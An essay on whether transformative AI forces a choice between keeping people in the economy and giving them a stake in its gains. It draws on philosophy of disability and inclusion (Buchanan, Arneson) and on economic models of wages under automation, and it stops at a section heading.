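# Including everyone in the economy or giving everyone a stake: human participation, cognitive enhancement and the sharing of gains from transformative AI

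## Taking part in the economy and having a share of it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people, and so can change the whole economy. Companies and researchers who expect it tend to make two promises to everyone else. The first is that everyone will still be able to contribute by doing things that others want and will pay for. The second is that everyone will receive part of what is produced, whoever or whatever does the work. The two promises are easy to confuse today because most working-age adults get their income by working. If machines did most of the work, a society might be able to keep only one of them. Much of the debate over sharing the gains from AI is about which promise to keep, and whether receiving a share can make up for not contributing.

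OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made proposals for both. Its paper for ministers of the G20 countries, *The Participation Economy* (2026), is mostly about contributing to the economy. The company expects people to direct teams of AI agents, programs that work out how to reach a goal and carry out the steps. People would still set the goals, judge the results and answer for them. The paper proposes judging any use of AI by whether it widens what people can "initiate, decide, create, or own" or mainly helps an institution to monitor and control them.

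Five months earlier the company had put forward something quite different. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes at length from its policy paper of April 2026, which includes a plan for a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or pay for things on their behalf. Every citizen would hold a stake in the growth that AI brings, including citizens who own no investments. Nothing in the plan depends on the citizen doing anything. (On its page for the paper, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".)

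The wording blurs the promise of taking part in the economy with the promise of having a share of it. In the passage that Gardels quotes, the fund lets more people "participate directly in the upside of AI-driven growth", where "participate" seems to mean receiving money. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write on OpenAI's behalf that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity, which is not quite the same as promising everyone a share. They also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and they reserve for people the long-term role of deciding what is worth doing.

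Elon Musk offers an almost pure version of the promise that people can receive a share of the economy without taking part in it. Rogelberg (2026) reports his prediction that within a couple of decades work will be optional and money irrelevant. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* describes his proposal for a guaranteed paycheck from the federal government to address the unemployment AI would cause. The two ideas are in tension, since an income would be of little use if money were irrelevant, but neither requires anyone to have a job.

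### People who already have one without the other

Pensioners receive an income without contributing paid work. Euronews (2025), using OECD figures for 27 European countries, put public payouts at 66% of the income of people aged 65 and over, work at 21%, capital at 7% and private occupational pensions at 6%. Capital provides a much larger share in some countries. The OECD's *Incomes of older people* puts it at over 40% of older people's income in Canada and over 20% in Denmark, Korea and the United States. A life without wages is not always precarious. The Federal Reserve's *Income and Expenses* found that 17% of retired Americans had incomes that varied from month to month, against 34% of those who had not retired.

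The pensioner is an imperfect model for a world without work, though, because pensioners have usually earned their pensions by working, and someone who has never had a job cannot have done that. A legislature can also let pensions shrink. The National Institute on Retirement Security (2026), an American research body, notes that the main US public pension fund is on course to run out in late 2032, after which it could pay about 78% of scheduled benefits unless Congress acts.

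A worker with no savings has the reverse problem. In the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, which covers 2025, 18% of American adults said they could not meet a $100 emergency expense from savings alone. Thirty percent could not have covered three months of expenses after losing their main income, even by borrowing or selling things. These figures include adults without jobs, but people on low incomes clearly tend to have less saved. Only 21% of adults with family incomes under $25,000 had put aside three months' expenses, compared with 75% of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more. The National Institute on Retirement Security puts the median American's retirement savings at $955, while the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of equities, according to Gardels. Many people contribute to a very productive economy but own almost none of it, and all they can expect from it is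 their next pay cheque.

### Participation, inclusion and enhancement

Participating in the economy means doing work or making decisions that others have reason to pay for. A fund manager participates, but someone who inherits an index fund and never looks at it does not, however much it earns. The definition says "have reason to pay for" so that it includes valuable work that is unpaid. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that women work 53 hours a week on average and men 43, including housework and care. People have good reason to pay for care, and often do when no relative is around to provide it, so a parent or carer at home also participates.

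An economy is inclusive when its institutions let people of widely differing abilities take part in it, rather than only receive support. The treatment of disabled people shows how different the two can be. The Federal Reserve found that 49% of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a disability had worked for pay in the previous month, compared with 80% of those without one. Some disabled people who do not work receive benefits, but certain benefits have asset limits, which discourage recipients from saving. Such a system supports people without including them in the economy, and makes it harder for them to acquire a share of it.

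Cognitive enhancement is a deliberate intervention that raises a person's mental capacities, by drugs, genetic selection or editing, brain implants or other means. An unenhanced person has had no such intervention, whether by choice or because of cost or other circumstances. The AI agents in OpenAI's plan are tools that don't change the mental capacities of the person directing them, so someone running fifty agents from a laptop is still unenhanced.

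Definitions of transformative AI differ in strictness. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) requires that unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) addresses the still more demanding prospect of superintelligence. It describes cheap machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, but allows for buyers who specifically want things made by hand. "Nearly all" leaves room for that exception, and its size may matter quite a lot.

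### What a stake is a stake in

A stake is a secure claim, one that does not depend on working, either on the wealth an economy produces or on decisions about it. The claim on wealth and the claim on decisions can come separately. A citizen of a democracy with an empty bank account has a vote. A foreigner with a large shareholding in the same country may have none, and a small shareholder's say in a company is close to nothing. (Voting is often called political participation. In the terms used above it is a stake in decisions, since nobody pays a voter for voting.)

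Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to spread power widely, as well as wealth. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all, even though the expected number of lives is the same. People mostly want enough control to run their own affairs, so a scheme that guarantees each person some power, or a set of inalienable rights, serves nearly everyone better than one that gives all the power to a few winners. But wealth and power each tend to bring the other. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth of citizens in France and South Korea provide most of the money that people donate to politics.

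Claims on wealth also differ in what they guarantee. A floor guarantees an absolute standard of living, while a share guarantees a fraction of the total. The choice may not matter much from one year to the next in a slow-growing economy, but it matters enormously in a fast-growing one, because a share grows with the economy. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of world output would pay every human being $40,000 a year. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2018 size, which is about six doublings.

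If output doubles once more, with population and prices unchanged, the $40,000 floor costs 2.5% of output instead of 5%, and everyone on it is as well off as before. A 5% share pays $80,000. After ten further doublings, the floor costs about 0.0024% of output, while the share pays each person roughly $82 million. The share therefore protects people from being left behind as the economy grows. Ten doublings took centuries in the past, but Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that an economy run on emulated human brains could double every year or even every month. In a downturn, the floor protects people better against poverty. If output halved from the original level, people with a share would drop to $20,000, while people on the floor would keep their $40,000, provided somebody was still willing to pay 10% of output for it.

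A policy's name does not determine which of these it provides. Growiec and colleagues point out that a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy if the amount is fixed. A payment tied to total output works as a share. Universal basic capital, which gives each person a right to part of the income from capital, keeps pace with the capital stock without adjustment.

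### Why the two promises might conflict

None of this would force a choice if people could go on working as before and collect a stake as well. The case for thinking they cannot runs in four steps:

1. Once transformative AI arrives, work by unenhanced people will not earn a living.
2. Participation will then require substantial cognitive enhancement.
3. Many people will be unable or unwilling to be enhanced.
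4. So the most productive economy will exclude many people from participation.

The opening claim is about pay, and it could be true even while people remained employed. Where a machine can do a whole job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs, and that cost may fall below what a person needs to live on. Someone who could still find work at a few cents an hour would technically meet the definition of participating, so "participation" in the later steps has to mean taking part on terms that provide enough to live on.

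The claim about enhancement already has advocates. Worldcrunch's *Plugged in*, an opinion piece, complains that elites built the knowledge society for people with high IQs and sidelined the rest, without any thought of "democratizing biological intelligence". OpenAI implicitly rejects the claim, since its hope for a participation economy relies on better tools for people as they are. The claim makes enhancement necessary for participation but does not guarantee that it would be enough. If even enhanced people could not keep up with the machines, the conclusion would still follow, and more people would be excluded.

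Some people may be unable to get cognitive enhancement because they cannot afford it, no nearby clinic offers it, or it does not work on them. Others may be unwilling because they fear the risks or think it is wrong. The argument applies equally to all of them, since they all end up outside the economy. Whether others owe them all the same thing is a separate question.

If the conclusion holds, a society has a choice. It can keep the economy open, by preserving jobs and institutions that people of ordinary abilities can manage, and accept some loss of output. Or it can let the economy narrow to those who can keep up, human or machine, and guarantee everybody else a stake. Philosophers call the set of institutions at issue the dominant cooperative scheme, and its entry requirements determine who can take part fully. If the narrow economy would produce 100 and the open one 90, keeping it open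 gives up 10. Supporters of narrowing will say that the 10 could have gone to the people left out, and supporters of openness will answer that a payment is a poor substitute for taking part. A society could also combine the two, keeping some roles open and giving everyone a smaller stake, but it would still have to decide how much output to give up for openness.

### Three people to test the answers on

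The choice looks different depending on whom it leaves out, and three imaginary people will help to keep the differences in view.

A bookkeeper in Ohio with no savings would be in trouble within weeks if her work stopped paying. But the firms that own the AI are in her country and subject to laws made by people she helps to elect, and a fund for "every citizen" would include her. Her difficulty is getting her own government to act and to keep acting.

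A second bookkeeper does much the same work in Malawi, which has no such firms. Average income in Sub-Saharan Africa is about €10 a day, against €125 in North America and Oceania, even after the World Inequality Lab adjusts for differences in prices. The gap starts in childhood, with yearly education spending per child of about €220 in Sub-Saharan Africa and €9,020 in North America and Oceania. AI could take this bookkeeper's job just as easily, but the profits would be made abroad. Growiec and colleagues model this case by letting foreigners own part of a country's capital and AI. As the foreign-owned part grows, inequality within the country can fall, because the people getting rich live elsewhere, but the country's total income falls too. Malawi's government then has less to tax, and the bookkeeper has no vote where the AI firms are. Bostrom and colleagues describe someone in the same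 position, a village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears her share of its risks. They conclude that fairness requires that she receive some of the benefit, a principle they call universal benefit.

The third person is an architect with a paid-off house and a large portfolio of shares. She could afford any enhancement on the market but refuses them all because she believes people should not remake their own minds. The AI boom makes her richer every year. If the four steps are right, it also ends her career, because clients can get better buildings from machines or enhanced rivals. She needs no floor and already has a share. Any complaint she has would be about losing her place in the work, and her neighbours may reply that she could have kept it by accepting enhancement.

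## Inclusion as a question of justice

Philosophers were discussing people in the architect's position well before anyone attributed it to AI, mostly in connection with disability. Much of the argument goes back to Daniel Wikler's 1979 article *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded*, whose title uses the language of its time. In *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* (2002), Arneson credits Wikler with being the first to observe that whether a person is disabled depends both on their traits and on how well those traits match the tasks that the surrounding society sets.

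Wikler illustrated the point in a later book chapter, which Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*. People with mild intellectual disabilities often do not seem slow on certain kinds of farm, but they do as soon as they move to a city. Their minds are the same, but the majority has arranged city life to suit itself, with leases and bank loans that most people can just about manage. Anyone who can't manage them becomes incompetent, and others may then take over that person's decisions to protect them.

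The observation has limits. Fibromyalgia causes pain and exhaustion in any society, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) lists it among the conditions whose burdens no change of surroundings would remove. A society also does not wrong everyone its arrangements disadvantage. A town that spends most of its arts budget on a concert hall instead of a museum disadvantages its deaf residents, but whether this is unjust depends on what the museum would have cost and what else those residents can enjoy. Still, if Wikler is right, the people who design jobs, schools and laws partly decide who will be disabled.

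### The choice of a cooperative scheme

Allen Buchanan, another American philosopher, turned this into a problem about justice, though he did not start from disability. He wrote *The Morality of Inclusion* (Buchanan, 1993) when old states were breaking up, new economies were replacing state socialism, and some prosperous regions had a motive to leave their poorer neighbours behind. He asked whether people have a general obligation, one that does not depend on promises or past cooperation, to let others into their states or economies when those others would benefit. He granted that long cooperation can also create a temporary duty on both sides not to pull out suddenly, without compensation or help with the transition. The bookkeeper in Ohio could appeal to that temporary duty if she has worked for years for the businesses that are about to replace her. The bookkeeper in Malawi has probably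 never dealt with an AI company, so she would need the general obligation.

Whether a general obligation exists depends on why people owe each other justice. One view, which Buchanan calls "justice as self-interested reciprocity", holds that people owe justice only to those who can benefit them or, in older versions, harm them. David Gauthier is its most systematic modern defender. Buchanan also finds a hint of it in David Hume, who speculated that creatures much like us but powerless to harm us could hope for our mercy but not expect justice. On this view, someone with nothing to offer has no claim to inclusion, though Gauthier does allow everyone a right not to be made worse off by others. Buchanan considers that right an ad hoc addition to soften a harsh theory. He contrasts the reciprocity view with subject-centred theories, such as Kant's, on which people have rights because of what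 they are, regardless of what they contribute.

In *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled*, Buchanan (1996) applied the argument to genetics. He distinguished a defect, which is a fact about someone's body or genes, from a disability, which also depends on what others expect the person to do. Dyslexia, for instance, is a serious problem in an office but would be no problem in a society without writing. A society can therefore remove a disability by changing either the person or the tasks. Some disability-rights advocates objected that genetic intervention expresses a low opinion of people who already live with the condition.

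Buchanan and Wikler then joined Dan Brock and Norman Daniels to write *From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book on genetics and justice. Buchanan was the main author of its chapter on inclusion, which, in Arneson's summary, is about how a society should choose its dominant cooperative scheme, including the market, government and education. People made the requirements for taking part and can change them, and any set of requirements lets some people in and may keep others out. The four writers complained that theorists of justice had concentrated on how to divide what cooperation produces, and that almost all had "failed to identify the problem" of choosing the scheme "as one of justice".

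They described two interests that can conflict even when nobody is greedy or prejudiced. People who fall short of the entry requirements have an interest in taking part fully, because that would give them the standing of equals who contribute as well as receive. The other is the maximizing interest, each person's legitimate interest in access to the most productive and rewarding scheme that he or she can take part in effectively.

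The authors compared the choice to a family deciding which card games to play. If the family plays only games that a young child can understand, the child is never left out, but the adults get tired of Go Fish. They feared that a society rebuilt so that people with cognitive impairments could take part in everything would be "dumbed down". The philosopher Jonathan Wolff shares the worry and, following Wikler, gives the example of contracts. Much of modern life relies on legally enforceable agreements, which require that the people signing can understand them. Wolff thinks that lowering this requirement would be enormously expensive. He would instead give people with cognitive disabilities a budget for support, with as much control over it as possible.

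The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a family need not play one game all evening. Everyone can join in some games, the family can adapt others, and a few will stay out of the child's reach, just as most games are out of most people's reach because nobody has time to master them all. The law could similarly set different standards of competence for different contracts, so that a person might be able to sign a phone contract but not a mortgage. Plainer instructions and flexible hours would also help many workers who have no impairment. This answer works well where activities can run side by side, but less well for systems such as payments or courts, which have to work in much the same way for everyone who uses them.

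Buchanan and his co-authors did not say how much the adults should give up for the child. They tentatively suggested that a society might first have to bring as many people as possible up to a good enough level of participation. Above that level, it could give more weight to making the scheme productive.

### Arneson's objections

Arneson thought the book had presented an old problem as a new one. Every human society has had members of widely varying ability. Anyone who believes that the better-off owe something to the worse-off already has a view about disabled people, provided that disability is one way of being worse off. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the most influential modern book on justice, does leave disabled people out, but deliberately. To keep things simple, Rawls assumed that all citizens can contribute to society throughout their lives, and later theorists dropped this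 assumption.

Buchanan and his co-authors could answer that sharing the benefits of cooperation with disabled people is separate from choosing the scheme, and that the choice of scheme comes first. Arneson expected this answer and rejected it. He argued that a society already has to compare the available schemes to divide those benefits fairly, because a different scheme might produce more or divide it better. Sometimes fairness will require a small change, such as altering who qualifies for food stamps, and sometimes replacing a socialist economy with a capitalist one, or the reverse.

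Arneson also disliked the idea of inclusion as a single big decision. In practice, societies decide about inclusion piece by piece, and they can reasonably include someone in one activity but not another. He thought justice might require the state to push firms to provide paid jobs for people with severe intellectual disabilities, but that would not mean politicians must pitch every debate at a level those people could understand. For some severe mental illnesses, he suggested the opposite combination, in which people would keep the vote but the state would make no special effort to place them in jobs that depend on close coordination.

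Arneson next criticized the suggestion that a good-enough level of participation should come first. This could mean giving strict priority to getting as many people as possible to that level, or to any gain for people below it, whether or not they can reach it. Either priority can require absurd sacrifices from others. Suppose that 50 on some scale is good enough, and that moving one person from 48 to 49 would take the same resources as raising a thousand people from 51 to 60. If every gain below 50 comes first, society must help the one person. Putting first the goal of getting people to 50 can require equally large sacrifices. Arneson held that however badly off someone is, a small benefit to that person can require others to give up so much that the others should come first.

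Finally, Arneson denied that anyone could draw the line without being arbitrary. Lives range from terrible to wonderful with no break in between, and it is always better to be nearer the top. This objection seems less damaging than the one about cost. Laws often use thresholds, such as a voting age of 18, without assuming that people change suddenly on their birthday. He also accepts that real policies must rely on markers that officials can check. But Buchanan and his co-authors wanted more than a rule of thumb for officials, and they would still need to explain why one level of participation matters more than the levels just above and below it.

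Arneson's claim that inclusion is just part of fair division is more open to dispute. Many philosophers distinguish an unfair distribution of goods from the injustice of treating some people as inferiors, which a person could suffer even while receiving a generous income. *Citizenship, Ability and Contribution* (2023) starts from the question of what a just society should do so that people with significant cognitive disabilities see themselves, and are seen by others, as full and equal citizens. A larger payment would not obviously achieve that. Arneson can reply that loss of standing makes a life go worse, so he already counts it as a loss of well-being. Much of his disagreement with Buchanan is about whether equal standing is one good among others, which a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh, or something people owe each other before they add up gains.

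### Giving priority to the worse-off

Arneson prefers prioritarianism, the principle that a gain in well-being is more valuable the larger it is and the lower the recipient's lifetime well-being. In mathematical terms, a society should maximize the sum of *f*(*u*) over all its members, where *u* is a person's lifetime well-being and *f* is a function that always rises but becomes less and less steep.

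Arneson gives no formula for *f*, but the square root can serve as an example. Raising someone from 100 to 121 adds 1 to the sum, because the square root goes from 10 to 11. Someone at 400 must reach 441 to add as much. So a gain of 21 for the first person counts as much as a gain of 41 for the second. Unlike a strict priority for everyone below a line, this weighting limits what others must give up. Disability usually makes people worse off, which is a reason to help them, but some severe disabilities also reduce how much good a given sum of money does. At some point the same money will do more weighted good elsewhere.

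In this theory, well-being means access to the full range of important human goods, rather than income or cheerfulness. Arneson therefore says that even Tiny Tim, the happy disabled boy in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, suffers a misfortune. If doing work that others need is one of these important goods, a person living contentedly on a grant has still lost something, and a prioritarian has to count that loss.

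The obvious objection to prioritarianism is that it gives no definite answers until someone says how much extra weight the gains of the worse-off should get. Arneson admits that he does not know, and that the objection "has some force". If the extra weight is close to zero, prioritarianism becomes utilitarianism, which adds up well-being without regard to who has it. If the weight is infinite, it becomes leximin, on which the smallest benefit to the worst-off person outranks any benefit to people who are better off. He rejects both as too extreme and recommends a "Goldilocks principle" in between. He adds that the weight is at least what a society needs to work out. Buchanan and his co-authors have a similar problem, since they do not say what level of participation is good enough.

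### Two schemes for a hundred people

A simple example shows where the two approaches differ. Imagine a society of 100 people that must choose between two schemes. In the open scheme, everyone can take part, and each person produces 100 units. In the demanding scheme, 60 people produce 400 units each, and the other 40 cannot meet the entry requirements and produce nothing. The society can tax the 60 to support the 40. For simplicity, assume the tax does not make anybody work less.

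| Arrangement | Income of each of the sixty | Income of each of the forty | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open scheme | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Demanding scheme, no grant | 400 | 0 | 24,000 |
| Demanding scheme, grant of 100 | about 333 | 100 | 24,000 |
| Demanding scheme, equal incomes | 240 | 240 | 24,000 |

A grant of 100 to each of the forty costs 4,000, or about 67 for each of the sixty. Nobody then has a lower income than in the open scheme, and the sixty have more than three times as much. Income therefore gives no reason to prefer the open scheme. Anyone who still supports it must think that taking part has value apart from the money it brings in.

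Buchanan does think so. On his account, a person has a maximizing interest in the best scheme they can take part in effectively, which is the demanding scheme for the sixty and the open one for the forty. A grant gives the forty money but serves neither this interest nor their interest in inclusion. Under the tentative proposal, the society must first raise as many people as it can to a good-enough level of participation, and a grant of any size does nothing towards that. If the work in the open scheme is good enough, and no other arrangement would include the forty, the proposal favours the open scheme even though it lowers the society's output by 14,000. It is hard to say how firmly Buchanan would stand by this. He offered the proposal tentatively, and since he worries about adults being stuck with Go Fish, he would surely be troubled by a rule that cuts sixty people's output by three-quarters.

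Arneson would begin with how well everyone's life goes. If income were all that mattered, he would prefer the demanding scheme with the grant to the open scheme under any weighting, since it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. He would also want a larger grant, because another unit of income is worth more to someone on 100 than to someone on 333. Without a grant, which scheme is better depends on the weights. If each income counts as its square root, the demanding scheme scores 1,200 and the open scheme 1,000, so on that weighting a society could leave forty people with nothing and still have chosen correctly. Under leximin the open scheme is better, as it would be under many weightings between the two.

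Now suppose that taking part adds *v* to a person's well-being, in the same units as income. With the grant fixed at 100, the forty each lose *v* under the demanding scheme, while the sixty each gain about 233. A utilitarian would choose the open scheme only if *v* exceeded 350, three and a half times the income it provides. With square roots, *v* would have to exceed about 235. For someone who accepts leximin, any positive value is enough. So unless the society is willing to pay a larger grant, the choice could depend entirely on the weight that Arneson leaves unspecified.

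If money can make up for losing one's place in the economy, a prioritarian has little reason to keep the economy open. Suppose *v* is 50. A grant of 150 fully compensates each of the forty and leaves each of the sixty with 300. The society can compensate the forty in this way for any *v* up to 350 without leaving the sixty worse off than in the open scheme. A prioritarian who thinks money can't replace taking part, because work provides something money doesn't buy, must still weigh the loss to the forty against the gains to the sixty. Evidence about what people lose when they stop working therefore matters a great deal.

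Arneson would probably also object to limiting the choice to two schemes. Suppose the society could create useful jobs for the forty within the demanding scheme, at an extra cost of 50 each on top of the grant. This would cost another 2,000 in total and leave each of the sixty with 300. Buchanan might well accept the result too, provided that the jobs were real enough to count as participation. The example also assumes that the forty cannot continue the old scheme among themselves. If they could, and still produced 100 each, total output would be 28,000 and nobody would need a grant to reach 100. The hard conflict arises only if the demanding scheme takes away the customers, land or other things that the open one needs.

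### When machines set the entry requirement

In Wikler's city, most people can cope with the city's requirements, which they set themselves. Transformative AI could put nearly everyone in the position of the person from the farm. Suppose 2 people out of the 100 can use machines to produce 40,000 between them, and the other 98 can produce nothing that anyone would pay for. Giving each of the 98 a grant of 100 costs 9,800 and still leaves the two producers with 15,100 each.

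The maximizing interest then loses most of its force as an argument for the demanding scheme. The open scheme is the most productive one in which the ninety-eight can take part effectively, as it was for the forty earlier, so it now serves both almost everyone's maximizing interest and their interest in being included. The demanding scheme would give most people a bigger income from other people's machines. That may be an excellent reason to want it, but it is not the reason Buchanan and his co-authors had in mind. In the card-game comparison, the adults are no longer bored by Go Fish. Nobody at the table can play the better game, and the family has to decide whether to let computers play it for prize money.

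The prize money can grow as the machines improve. With output at 40,000, the society could fully compensate the ninety-eight if each valued taking part at no more than about 306. If the machines doubled their output to 80,000, the limit would rise to about 714. On these assumptions, anyone who puts a fixed price on participation will eventually accept the demanding scheme, provided the machines keep improving and their owners pay. With such growth, the case for openness holds only if participation has a value that money cannot match, or if people have reason to doubt that the payments will continue.

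Being left out may also do less damage to a person's standing when almost everyone is left out. Excluding a disabled minority is wrong partly because it marks them as inferior to their neighbours, but ninety-eight people on the same grant would have only the other two to be compared with. They might still miss having something useful to do, but that complaint would differ from the one disabled people usually make and would call for a different remedy.

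Justice as self-interested reciprocity would be much harder to accept if machines did nearly all the work. When philosophers discussed this view in connection with disability, its defenders could expect to be among the people owed justice. But if machines did nearly all the work, almost everyone would have nothing to offer and therefore no claim, including most of the people who now find the view attractive. A subject-centred theory avoids this problem because it doesn't make a person's rights depend on being useful.

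Machines could also lower the entry requirement. A program that explains a lease in plain words and warns the tenant about its worst clause would let some of the people in Wikler's example manage in the city. OpenAI's hope that ordinary people will direct teams of AI agents is the same idea on a larger scale. This approach changes the tasks rather than the person's mind, as disability-rights advocates have long asked employers to do. But unlike a wheelchair ramp, an AI agent might be able to do the job of the person it helps.

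## Whether unenhanced people could still earn a living

Ninety-eight of the hundred people in that example could produce nothing that anyone would pay for. Economists have an old reason to doubt that this could happen. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the weaker country can concentrate on whatever it is least bad at. This principle, called comparative advantage, also applies to people and machines. It suggests that people could always find some useful work, but it does not guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on.

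### An hour's work for ten cents

Suppose an AI worker, meaning a program and the computer it runs on, rents for $1 an hour. In an hour it can make 100 units of product A or 10 units of product B, while a person can make 1 unit of either. The machine gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes, and the person gives up only 1, so the person should make B. Each hour of the person's work then frees six minutes of the machine's time, enough to make 10 more units of A. The two sides can split this gain so that both do better than they would without trade.

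This reasoning does not set a lower limit on wages. If firms can rent as many AI workers as they like at $1 an hour, competition will push the price of A down to 1 cent and the price of B to 10 cents. An employer will then pay a person at most 10 cents for an hour of work, because an AI worker can make the same amount of B for that price. A sixty-hour week would earn at most $6. Making B would still be the better choice, since making A would earn only 1 cent an hour.

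Machines may keep making even the products that people are relatively better at making, which would limit what people can charge for them. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains that when one of two trading partners is large enough, it makes both products, and its costs set their relative price. AI workers in unlimited supply would be such a partner. According to a reader's comment on *What about the horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, producing another human worker takes about 20 years and costs around $300,000, while producing another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

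If the person earned $20 an hour before the machines arrived, and a unit of A or B cost $20, an hour's pay bought one unit of either. The wage has since fallen by 99.5%, to 10 cents an hour, but prices have fallen too, so an hour's pay now buys 10 units of A or, as before, 1 unit of B. If the machines became ten times faster at making both products, the wage would fall to 1 cent and would still buy 10 units of A. So the person's standard of living depends on how hard their best task is for machines compared with other tasks, and on the price of anything that machines cannot make cheaper.

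Land is the obvious example. Suppose the person works eight hours a day for 80 cents, spends 40 cents on A and 30 cents on a room, and has 10 cents left. If data-centre companies want the site and push the rent up to $1 a day, the person cannot afford the room even by giving up everything else. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases its warning on inputs like land. When investment cannot quickly expand the supply of something essential, each additional worker, human or machine, adds less to output and wages fall, while machines can keep working even at a wage too low to feed a person.

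A shortage of computing power would have the opposite effect. Suppose the number of AI workers is limited and each can earn $500 an hour making new medicines, which people cannot make. A firm that moves one of them to B for an hour gives up $500 to get 10 units, so it will do this only if B sells for at least $50 a unit. The person could then earn up to $50 an hour, provided buyers value B that highly. In general, people gain when the machines' inputs are scarce and lose when the things people live on are scarce. An electricity shortage has both effects, because it limits the number of AI workers and raises household bills.

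### Wages in the economic models

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is an influential earlier account of what could happen to wages. Korinek and Suh use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain point in the ranking, and that point rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so having more of one is little use without the rest.

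While labour is scarce, a worker earns more than a unit of capital (machines and other equipment). That advantage disappears once the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as abundant as labour, and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Their formulas then give the following results, with the wage without automation set at 1.

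| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation raises wages, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks left, and the wage falls by about 85% from its peak, back to its level in an economy without machines. Once machines can do everything, adding capital no longer raises wages. With 1,000 units of capital per worker instead of 10, output per worker would be 1,001, the wage would still be 1, and labour's share of output would be about 0.1%.

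Before that point, more capital does raise wages, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be and enough hard ones remain. They also simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The economy then grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, but wages collapse. In another simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation, then recover as investment catches up. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most people's work loses much of its value.

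Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages, though not about labour's share. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which growth requires, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. In both categories, a person's wage cannot stay above the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income approaches zero because computing power keeps growing while the amount of human work does not. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and perhaps 10^54 for all the world's computers in the distant future. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10^26 of total computing power.

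He argues that total wages would nevertheless hold up. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to their old way of working, they would produce what they produced before. But a competitive economy already maximizes total output, so the move could not increase it. The workers must therefore be producing at least as much where they are, and in a competitive market they earn what they produce.

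The proof does not rule out a large fall from today's wages, because it starts from an economy with no computing power, like the first row of the table. The "collapse" in Korinek and Suh's model would therefore not contradict it. It also guarantees only the sum of wages, so bookkeepers could lose while electricians gained. The workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if they have to compete with AI companies for these. He answers that AI would help to expand the supply, and that the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But the bookkeeper in Ohio has no savings, and if she owns no land either, she would gain nothing from rising land income and would pay more rent.

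How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo finds that workers move gradually from one task to the next and total wages rise as they do. If the limit is that nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a worker's pay can drop abruptly once machines can do the last task the worker could have moved to.

Labour's share of income and the wage can move in opposite directions. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, more automation lowers the share but raises wages. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, and that its fall accounted for 16% of American real wage growth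 between 1954 and 2019. These estimates come from economies in which capital still needs workers, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if capital no longer needed them.

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect of more AI on workers depends on σ, a measure of how easily AI can replace labour. More AI reduces labour's share of income whenever σ is above 1, but it raises the wage as long as σ is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. If α is one third, more AI leads to a higher wage but a smaller labour share when σ is between 1 and 3, and both fall when σ is above 3. AI that could replace people in nearly all work would presumably have a very high σ.

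In the model that Growiec and colleagues built to compare redistributive policies, people keep a stable share of income as long as AI remains a tool that depends on them. After transformative AI, the share going to computers and robots approaches 100%. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect workers to become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI, which could happen even if wages rose. They say unemployment would depend partly on how many people were willing to work for any wage. They also note that a shortage of robots might help manual workers for a while at the expense of office workers.

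### Why people might go on paying people

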